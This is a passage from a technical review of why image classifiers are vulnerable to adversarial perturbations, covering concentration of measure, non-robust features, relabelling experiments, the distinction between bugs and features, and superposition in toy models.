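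A search over half-spaces on CIFAR-10 found one that contained 5.22% of the test images, with only 6.28% in it or within 8/255 of it. A classifier that misclassified exactly the images in this half-space would have a robust accuracy of nearly 94%, compared with 75.28% for the best trained model cited at the start. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had earlier found only a region that covered about 18% of the images when expanded by the same distance. The half-space result shows that the distribution of CIFAR-10 images does not make the observed vulnerability of classifiers unavoidable.

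Prescott and colleagues point out that this hypothetical classifier may be impossible to learn, because they defined it by changing the correct labels inside the half-space. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a limit calculated without labels is unrealistic. Real classifiers make mistakes on images whose correct label is hard to determine, and those images need not lie together on one side of a flat boundary. The true limit may therefore be below 94%. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) proposes that a robust classifier may exist but take too much computation to find.

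### When errors are absent or far away

Robust classifiers exist for the two spheres. Comparing a point's distance from the origin with 1.15 classifies every point correctly, even after any perturbation shorter than 0.15. The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues does not apply to this rule because the rule makes no errors. A network with squared activations learned a perfect rule from 50 million points. The same network trained on only one million points made no errors on 20 million random tests, but more than half of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were wrong, and an attacker could find errors.

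*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds another robust classifier for this task by linking points that are less than a set distance apart. In high dimensions, two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and a point on one sphere is about 1.64 from a point on the other. A threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore links all the inner points and leaves the outer points isolated. A nearest-neighbour rule fails here because the outer points are closer to points on the inner sphere than to one another.

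If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest possible image is robust to every perturbation of size up to ε. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated, meaning that most of the class lies in a set of very small volume. This is different from concentration of measure, which makes robustness impossible when it applies to the data. Natural images plausibly satisfy the paper's condition, but that alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists.

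When data vary more in some directions than in others, the distance to the nearest error also depends on where the errors lie. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated this with two hypothetical sets of errors in the space of MNIST digits. The first set lay far out along the direction in which the digits vary most, and it contained 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59 from all of them. The second lay along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, and was only 0.084 away on average despite containing just 0.01% of them. Rarer errors can therefore be much closer, as expected if fragility comes from a boundary tilted towards directions of low variance. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of the digits, and its errors were 1.3 away on average. Its error rate did not force them to be that close, since the first hypothetical set contained more of the digits and was further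 away.

### Distances that do not match the theorem

On the cube, the theorem provides almost no information about the L∞ norm, which researchers use most. At a budget of 8/255, the formula gives 1 − 5U, which is negative even when the class fills the cube evenly. A better proof could not guarantee much more, because some classifiers resist small L∞ changes. If a classifier checks only whether one colour value is above 0.5, and images fill the cube evenly, an L∞ change of 8/255 can alter its answer for only about 6% of them. An L2 budget of 1 lets the attacker alter every answer, but this can require changing that colour value by up to half of its range.

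Fawzi and colleagues compared their theorem with measurements on CIFAR-10-like images from a generator with 100 random inputs. In the space of these inputs, or codes, where the data are evenly spread, the theorem predicts that a quarter of the images have perturbations no longer than 0.016 of a typical code's length. The measured figures for three networks were fairly close to this limit, at 0.0025 to 0.0036, or about four to six times smaller. In image space, where attackers work, the limit was 0.10 of an image's length. The measured figures were about 0.0002 for two ordinary networks and 0.002 for an adversarially trained one, roughly 500 and 50 times smaller than the limit.

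### Are people an exception?

Fawzi and colleagues point out that their theorem covers every way of dividing images into classes, including a person's. The theorem assumes that natural images come from a smooth generator with very many random inputs. If so, small perturbations that fool people must exist. People correctly classify most images that fool networks, which appears to show that adversarial examples are avoidable. But if people do withstand all small perturbations, the assumption is false.

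Existing tests do not rule out small perturbations that fool people, because researchers optimise their attacks against networks and cannot compute the gradients of a person's visual system. The theorem also does not imply that these perturbations would be imperceptible. Its limit for CIFAR-10 is 10% of an image's norm, so human vision could obey the theorem and still be far more robust than a network. People are therefore strong evidence that the perturbations that fool networks need not fool every good classifier, but they do not prove that a classifier can withstand all perturbations of that size.

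### How much of image space a network gives to each class

Salvatore and colleagues agree that natural images have few dimensions, and apply the geometric argument to networks instead of data. They propose that the inputs a network confidently assigns to a class fill so much of image space that every image is close to every class. They call this set of inputs a perceptual manifold. For a class c, it is

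{x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where D is the number of colour values and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to the class.

To sample the set, they started from random noise, with every colour value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They followed the gradient that raises the logarithm of the class's probability, moved any colour value outside the permitted range back to its limit, and stopped when the probability exceeded 0.9. They then calculated the participation ratio of up to a million samples:

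(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Each λᵢ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal axes. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in one class. Another estimate, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528 for a ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, showed a similar gap. Its set for a string of meaningless letters was as high-dimensional as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

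These figures measure how evenly the samples vary, not dimension in the strict sense. If a network's probabilities change continuously, the set contains all images close enough to any image in it. The set therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. The sampling method also affects the figures. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so samples that stop after a short step from noise will have almost the same ratio. The figure of 3,060 confirms that the set lies close to noise almost everywhere, but it does not separately measure the set's size.

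### The ellipsoid model and the 18 networks

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random colour values has a variance of 1/6. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The last term is the remaining distance to the ellipsoid's surface within the dimensions that it does have.

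In the simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. For the same radii, the formula gives about 11 in the full-dimensional case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A budget of 8/255 permits a squared L2 length of at most about 3, so even a full-dimensional ellipsoid is usually too far away for an attacker to reach, at about four times the permitted length. The model reproduces the trend but not the size of real adversarial perturbations. In the measurements on networks, the squared distance fell towards zero as the participation ratio rose, so real sets must be closer to typical images for reasons that the ellipsoid model omits.

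Those measurements covered 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. As the ratio fell, the squared distance from random noise to the set rose to about 600. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trends. Salvatore and colleagues describe the correlations as clear but give no coefficients.

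The samples for ordinary networks looked like noise, but some of the horse, dog and deer samples for a network with 71.07% robust accuracy were recognisable. The participation ratios for those three classes were between 80 and 140.

The evidence is correlational, since the study did not test whether lowering the dimension of a network's sets improves its robustness. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and improve robustness separately. The measurements of dimension and distance also start from the same noise. When the set is further from that noise, the measured distance is larger and the samples have more opportunity to lose the noise's even spread during the search, so the two measurements are not independent tests of the hypothesis.

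The confidence threshold also complicates the comparison. Robust networks usually give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give at least 95%. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore unusually high only for the robust networks, which could make their sets look smaller and more distant.

Robustness can also improve substantially without much reduction in dimension. One network has 43.21% robust accuracy, but its participation ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

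### Nearness does not fix the direction

These arguments concern how far away an error is, but transfer also depends on its direction. Suppose a network errs on a cap that covers 1% of the unit sphere in 500 dimensions and is centred on a direction w. A perturbation of length 0.2 along w moves about 98% of points into the cap, so it is universal. The isoperimetric inequality shows that a cap keeps errors furthest away, but it does not imply that a network's errors form a cap. If they lie in many small patches, different points may need different directions. The measured similarity between boundary normals near different images is an additional fact about networks that does not follow from the inequality.

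The same problem arises between models. Suppose a second network makes its errors in a cap centred on an unrelated direction. The cosine between the two directions is typically about 0.045, so the perturbation that fools the first network moves points only about 0.009 towards the second cap, which is 0.10 away. Both networks are equally vulnerable, but perturbations do not transfer between them. Geometry can explain transfer only if we also assume that different networks make errors in similar places, for example because of a common pattern in the data or a common design.

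Fawzi and colleagues proved that if two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of the images, and no class is too large, then at least 73% of the images have a perturbation of length 2L or less that changes both classifiers' answers. In the example with two caps, the sum of the two networks' perturbations would do this, as it did for the classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues trained on altered 3s and 7s. But an attacker who sees only the surrogate has no reason to choose that sum, and the theorem allows the two wrong answers to differ.

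## Predictive patterns that people do not see

Different networks might err in similar places because they learn the same patterns from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice, and that a small perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training favours any pattern that raises accuracy, so networks learn to rely on these too.

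### Useful features and robust features

For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

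E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A non-robust feature is useful, but an attacker can push its average correlation with the label below zero.

Suppose that each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A fixed pattern also moves each value up or down by 0.01 in one class, and the reverse pattern does so in the other. Nobody would notice the pattern, but a feature that adds up all the values, each multiplied by the sign of its shift in the pattern, has a usefulness of 0.98 out of a possible 1. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can reduce that to −2.1. Suppose also that the brightness of one patch differs visibly between the classes, at 0.2 above average in one and 0.2 below in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.12. This feature has a usefulness of only 0.86, but the same attacker can reduce it only to 0.72.

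Ordinary training would favour the faint pattern because it predicts the label better. Adversarial training measures the loss after the attack, so it favours the patch.

On this account, small adversarial perturbations exist because they reverse non-robust features. They transfer across models because those features belong to the data, so networks trained on separate samples are likely to learn similar ones. They also transfer across inputs if one fixed change reverses the feature in every image, as in the sum example, but the definition of a non-robust feature does not require this.

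Ilyas and colleagues interpret universal perturbations as evidence of non-robust features. However, Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations carry much less class information than perturbations made for a single image.

### The Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues worked the idea out exactly for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier outputs the sign of

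xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives large weights to directions in which the data hardly vary, whereas an L2 budget treats all directions alike. They prove that the loss an attacker can add depends on this mismatch. For a fixed total variance, the added loss is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. (In this theorem the attacker pays a penalty for the size of δ instead of obeying a budget.)

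They also prove that adversarial training keeps the true mean but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the budget. The result holds for small budgets and a slightly relaxed version of the problem.

For example, suppose the two classes have means (1, 0.05) and (−1, −0.05), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.02 in the two coordinates. The most accurate classifier has weights (1, 125) and is right 99.6% of the time, but its boundary is only 0.058 from each mean. If 1/λ is 0.1, robust training gives weights of about (0.84, 0.47). The boundary is then 0.90 from each mean, and accuracy falls to 85%.

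The accurate classifier's boundary is tilted, as Tanay and Griffin described. But here the low-variance direction carries a real class signal, so the boundaries of classifiers trained on separate samples tilt the same way.

Robustness does not always reduce accuracy, however. Ilyas and colleagues also give a distribution for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, although training with any standard loss produces a fragile one. Li and Li (2024) prove in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* that when networks are trained by gradient descent on structured data, standard training mainly learns the non-robust feature, while adversarial training strengthens the robust feature and suppresses the non-robust one.

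### Filtering the training images

To test whether fragility comes from the data, Ilyas and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 training set in which, as far as possible, only the features of a robust network predicted the label. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, altered it until the robust network gave it nearly the same features as x, and gave it x's label. Because the starting image was chosen without regard to that label, patterns left over from it should not help predict the label.

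They trained a new network on these robust images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they used the same procedure with an ordinary network to build a set of non-robust images. The control images still looked like the starting images, so most of their labels seemed wrong to a person. The table gives accuracies in per cent and perturbation budgets in the L2 norm.

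| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary training, robust images | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary training, non-robust images | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the robust images produced a less fragile network, so fragility depends partly on the data. The control shows that altering the images is not enough to make a network robust. The results also held when the new network's architecture differed from that of the network used to alter the images, so the images do not merely encode one network's weights.

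Training on robust images was still far less effective than adversarial training. In a variant where the alteration started from noise, the network's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 was 77.3% on its training images, 62.5% on new images altered in the same way and 48.3% on natural test images. About half of the drop in accuracy therefore came from moving to new images and half from moving to natural ones.

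Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 18.9% at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, and 12.4% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, which allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 0.87. The L2 figure fell to 8.2% without the usual random flips and crops during training.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the network trained on robust images had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They then used the network trained on robust images to build a second set of altered images, which again looked like their starting images. That network had evidently learned non-robust features from the robust images.

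One explanation is that robust features contain fragile parts. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An image of a whole dog also shows its nose, and ordinary training does not force a network to use the whole dog. On this view, the patterns are less alien than they seem from perturbations that look like noise.

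### Training on the wrong labels

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images connected to their labels only by a perturbation. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they computed a perturbation δ, with an L2 length of at most 0.5, that made an ordinary network output a chosen wrong class t. They labelled the altered image t, trained a new network on these relabelled images, and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

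In the random-label set, t was drawn at random from all classes. In the shifted-label set, t was always the class after the true one, so every aeroplane was labelled as a car and every car as a bird.

The network trained on the random-label set classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, and the one trained on the shifted-label set classified 43.7% correctly. Guessing would give 10%. On nine broad ImageNet classes, the networks scored 87.9% and 64.4%, respectively. The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 categories that make up the nine classes are dogs, so results on dogs could dominate the average.

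If perturbations exploited only chance patterns in the first network's training sample, a second network could not use them to classify new photographs. The experiment therefore rules out overfitting as the sole cause of adversarial examples. Accuracy was 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the result does not depend on years of tuning to the standard test images.

The experiment shows that a network can classify from these patterns, but it does not measure how much an ordinary network relies on them when the visible content also fits the label.

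A perturbation might also leak evidence for t by slightly changing robust features, such as visible shapes or colours. Even a little leakage could help a model predict the label in the random-label set, where the rest of the visible content is unrelated to the label. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh measured this effect in a published response and found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy.

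The shifted-label set is the main reply to the leakage objection. The visible content of its images consistently indicates the wrong class, so a network that learned from that content would call a new photograph of an aeroplane a car. The trained network instead gave the true class for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%. Slight leakage towards the label could hardly outweigh the full visible content of the image.

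A control gives a rough idea of how large the leakage might be. Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust network, which is much less affected by small changes than an ordinary one. Training on these images gave 25.2% accuracy with random labels and 5.8% with shifted labels. In the shifted case, the network predicted the shifted class for 65.5% of test images, so it had learned mainly from what people see. The 25.2% figure probably overestimates leakage in the original experiment, because an attack on an ordinary network can succeed without changing robust features.

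### Why a network can learn from perturbations

A linear classifier shows how a second model can learn from images that all seem mislabelled. Suppose that the first classifier has weights w. For each of n images, an attacker picks a label t, either +1 or −1 at random, and adds δ = εt·w/‖w‖. A simple learner then multiplies each altered image by its label and adds up the results to get its own weights:

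Σ t(x + δ) = Σ t·x + nε·w/‖w‖.

The label t disappears from the last term because t² is always 1. The images have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum grows only as √n, while the last term grows as n. With 10,000 images of length 20 and a budget of 0.5, the two terms have lengths of about 2,000 and 5,000, and the new weights have a cosine of about 0.93 with w. Shifted labels are the harder test because, when the labels are always the opposite of the true ones, the images no longer cancel and pull the weights the wrong way.

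*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves results of this kind for a network with one hidden layer, assuming that all training samples are perpendicular to one another. Under mild further conditions, a network trained on perturbations has the same decision boundary as one trained on the original samples, except in specific regions. Even perturbations that change only a few pixels carry enough class information for a network to learn from.

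Raw photographs do not meet the assumption, because their colour values are never negative and almost any two of them have a positive cosine similarity. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same team, drops the assumption and proves a result for any data distribution, but only for wide two-layer networks. For these networks, a classifier trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on correctly labelled, unaltered samples. Neither theorem covers the deep networks in the experiments.

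In the linear case, the second classifier recovers w whether or not people can see the patterns that w responds to. Successful learning therefore shows that perturbations carry information about the classes, but it doesn't show that the patterns are invisible to people. The control with the robust network is better evidence that they are invisible. The information could also reach the perturbation through features that overlap inside the network, as the next section explains.

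### From learning to transfer

If perturbations transfer because networks share non-robust features, they should transfer best to the architectures that learn those features most easily. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50. They also trained the same architectures on ordinary data and measured how often perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled these ordinarily trained networks.

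Architectures that learned more from the shifted-label images were also fooled more often by perturbations. This was also true for targeted attacks.

This test links non-robust features directly to transfer across models, which few of the other experiments do. But it has only five data points, and an architecture's similarity to ResNet-50 could affect both measurements. A similar architecture might learn well from ResNet-50's perturbations and be easily fooled by them even if the patterns came partly from the design rather than the data.

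### Perturbations that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not every adversarial example works through shared features. He trained ten further ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and looked for perturbations that fooled the original network but not the ten others. The attack minimised

L(f, x + δ, t) + average over the ensemble of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y),

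where f is the original network, the fᵢ are the ten others, t is the target class and y is the true class. He then tried the perturbations on a newly trained network that had played no part in the attack, and repeated the experiment with shifted labels. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns show how a network trained on the relabelled images classified ordinary test images.

| Attack | Fools original network | Transfers to new network | True class after training | Shifted class after training |
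|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost every time but rarely transferred to other networks. Networks trained on the perturbed images learned only the visible content. He concluded that standard attacks find features, but that there are also many bugs.

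Ilyas and colleagues replied that their thesis requires only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, since those would remain even if every bug were removed. They said they had never claimed that all do. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between useful features and transfer, because the perturbations that failed to transfer were also useless for learning. His dataset fell on the trend line from their five-architecture experiment.

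They also pointed out that their own shifted-label network had learned the non-robust association better than the visible one. That result depends on the set-up, because in Nakkiran's replication with the ordinary L∞ attack, the visible association was stronger, at 40.4% against 23.7% for the non-robust one.

The low accuracy could also result from the way Nakkiran built his perturbations. The second term of his loss pushes the ensemble's prediction for each image towards the true class, so the perturbation may add hidden evidence for that class. A network trained on shifted labels would learn to associate that evidence with the shifted class.

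Random labels avoid this problem because the added evidence has no connection with the label. When Crawford and colleagues ran that version, accuracy was 62.0% with ordinary perturbations and 11.3% with non-transferable ones, which is close to guessing. This confirms that the non-transferable perturbations carry hardly any usable information about the target class.

Nakkiran also built a dataset that, in his view, has no fragile features by any reasonable standard. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear rule separates black from white even after an L∞ perturbation of up to 0.9. Yet when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile when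 it began to fit the wrong labels. Overfitting can therefore cause adversarial examples, as Tanay and Griffin argued, even when the data has no fragile features.

Another objection, from Nakkiran, is that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous, because under it every dataset that has a useful feature also has non-robust ones. One can take a robust feature and add a large multiple of a quantity that is zero for every real image but changes quickly when an image is altered. The sum agrees with the robust feature on all the data, so it predicts the label just as well, but a small perturbation reverses its prediction.

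Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such combinations. They reply that their experiments rule them out as an explanation, because a network trained on the added quantity alone would fail on real images, where that quantity is always zero. Their case therefore relies more on the relabelling experiments than on the formal definition.

### Other ways of training

Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether non-robust features help a network that learns without labels. They compared supervised training with three alternatives. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of one image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. For each method, they trained a network on robust or non-robust images, added a linear readout, and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy with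 natural images.

The table gives some of the ratios for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training method | Robust images | Non-robust images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Diffusion model | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust images and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features also transferred poorly in the other direction. Images built from those of a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning but only 18.7% with supervised learning.

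Similarly, perturbations transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method, and that a feature should be called useful only if it helps under every method.

That standard is stricter than the original, which requires only correlation with the label. A pattern can predict "cat" without helping a network fill in a missing patch. Contrastive learning also crops and recolours its images heavily, which may destroy faint patterns before the network can learn them. The results therefore do not show that non-robust features fail to predict the class.

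Non-robust features explain transfer only partly, because networks also seem to need a similar training objective to share them. If the features depended on the data alone, any network trained on those data should be vulnerable to the same perturbations.

Part of the poor transfer comes from how the attacks work. When Li, Wang and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images to raise the contrastive loss, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. It fell to 59.8% when they removed the random image changes and an extra layer used only in contrastive training, and to 33.2% when they instead moved each image's features as far as possible from their original values. An attack on the classification loss reduced accuracy to 0.8%. A better-matched attack therefore removes some of the apparent difference between training methods, but a large gap remains.

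### Separating bugs from features

Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial example an adversarial bug if it exploits a quirk of one trained network without adding or removing a predictive pattern in the data. To tell bugs from features, they trained four more networks with the same design and procedure as the attacked one but different random starting weights. They compared the average output of these four networks on the original and perturbed images.

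Their measure uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge:

JS_Δ is the distance between the ensemble's outputs for x and x + δ, divided by the average distance between its outputs for pairs of natural images from the same two classes.

A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly changes the ensemble's output, so the example counts as a bug. A score of 1 means the output changes as much as it would between natural images of the two classes.

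On CIFAR-10, the share of bugs fell as the budget grew. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that scored below 0.1.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5 |

The same trend appeared with street-view house numbers. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features, and that gradient attacks tend to change features once the budget is large enough. For ordinary networks, the switch from bugs to features is almost complete at the usual budget of 8/255.

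These are shares of successful attacks, and far more attacks succeed at larger budgets. On the ordinary network, robust accuracy fell from 66.5% at a budget of 1/255 to 3.7% at 3/255. The share of all images affected by bugs therefore rose from roughly 22% to 38% between those budgets, before falling to almost nothing at still larger ones.

The trend may also reflect the perturbations' length as much as their kind. A longer perturbation often transfers where a short one in the same direction fails. A confident network's probabilities hardly change until an image nears the decision boundary, so the short perturbation could score close to 0 and the longer one close to 1. The measure would then count the short one as a bug and the longer one as a feature, although both exploit the same pattern. Crawford and colleagues did not compare directions at a fixed length, which would separate the two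 explanations.

The theory that perturbations transfer because they change features of the data risks being circular. If a researcher identifies those features by checking whether a perturbation affects other networks, the claim becomes true by definition. This test can support the theory only if its results also predict something other than transfer.

Crawford and colleagues checked two such predictions. The first is that a network should be able to learn from perturbations that change data features but not from bugs. The relabelling results with random labels match this prediction. The second is that a perturbation that works through learned features should still work after the image is augmented. Engineers augment training images with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, which encourages the network to ignore these changes.

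They tested this at a budget of 16/255. After the augmentations, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time and returned to their original label 4.5% of the time. Examples built by Nakkiran's method kept their target label 3.9% of the time and returned to their original label 85.7% of the time. This test uses only the attacked network, so the definition of the measure does not guarantee the result.

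Both checks therefore reduce the circularity, but they compare ordinary attacks with perturbations designed not to affect an ensemble. The low-scoring examples in the table came from an ordinary attack with a small budget, and nobody optimised them to avoid affecting other networks. The checks do not show that these examples are as useless for learning, or as easy to undo, as the designed perturbations. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that bugs and features probably lie on a spectrum.

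Another result suggests that bugs and features are distinct. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model towards weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it reduced the share of attacks scoring below 0.01 from 23.1% to 0.5%. The smallest L∞ change that moved the data features stayed at 0.013 on average, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. The method seems to remove bugs without making the features more robust, although these figures also rely on an ensemble to identify features.

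The ensemble also does not separate the influence of the data from that of the architecture. All its members have the same design as the attacked network, so a quirk that the design produces in every copy counts as a feature of the data. The deepfake experiment showed how strongly a shared design can affect transfer.

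## Overlapping features inside the network

Networks may also share weaknesses because of how they store what they have learned. A layer with 512 units has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but an image classifier may need to represent many more properties. If it stores them along overlapping directions, small changes to many properties can add up to a large error in the network's value for another.

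In this section, a feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear, that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activations move along that direction. Unlike the features Ilyas and colleagues define, a feature in this sense does not have to predict the label.

### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks that represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which they call superposition. Suppose that feature j has strength aⱼ and a direction vⱼ of length 1. The activations are then the sum of all the aⱼvⱼ, and projecting them onto vᵢ gives the reading of feature i:

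aᵢ + the sum over j ≠ i of aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

The sum is the interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features. It is zero for every input only if all the directions are perpendicular to each other, which is impossible with more features than dimensions.

A network can tolerate interference for two reasons. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so individual overlaps can be small. Most features are also absent from most inputs, and absent features cause no interference.

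Elhage and colleagues' toy model compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. With five features and two dimensions, the directions the network learned depended on how often the features were present. When they were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

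In a regular pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. A feature at full strength therefore produces a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbour, which a negative bias b can cancel. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and without it the model never used superposition.

### How small overlaps add up

Training limits interference on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose combinations of features that ordinary inputs never contain. Suppose one feature overlaps 100 others by 0.05 each, and the attacker may change every feature's strength by up to 0.05. Changing the feature itself moves its reading by 0.05. Changing one of the others moves that reading by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, but changing all 100 together moves it by 0.25. The total is 0.30, six times the direct effect.

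Suppose also that the network subtracts 0.10 from the reading before applying a ReLU. If only one or two of the other features are present at full strength, the interference is at most 0.10 and disappears. The attack leaves a false reading of 0.20, so a network can work well on ordinary inputs and still be vulnerable to the attack.

An attacker with an L2 budget gains much less from the other features. The best perturbation is proportional to the overlaps, (1, 0.05, ..., 0.05), and moves the reading by ε times the length of that vector, which is √(1 + 100 × 0.05²) = √1.25, or about 1.12. The other features therefore add only about 12% to the direct effect.

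This is Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument with features in place of pixels, and the strength of the effect again depends on the norm. If N features are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squares of any feature's overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself, add up to N/m, so the gain under an L2 budget is √(N/m). For 2,560 features in 512 dimensions, the gain is only about 2.2. Under an L∞ budget on the features, it is about 102 if the overlaps with other features are all of similar size.

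In these examples, the attacker sets each feature separately. With an image classifier, the attacker can only set pixels, and the Jacobian of the earlier layers determines which features a small pixel change can move. An L∞ budget on the pixels is not an L∞ budget on the features, so these gains do not carry over directly to images.

### Changing the overlap and changing the robustness

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The formula above suggests why. The model's loss is a squared error, and the square of the L2 gain is N/m, the number of features per dimension. (The formula leaves out the ReLU and the errors that the attack causes in other features.)

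This vulnerability, unlike fragility caused by too few training examples, can persist with unlimited data because superposition remains the best solution for sparse features. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to speculate about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. They trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, first changing superposition to see its effect on robustness, then changing robustness to see its effect on superposition.

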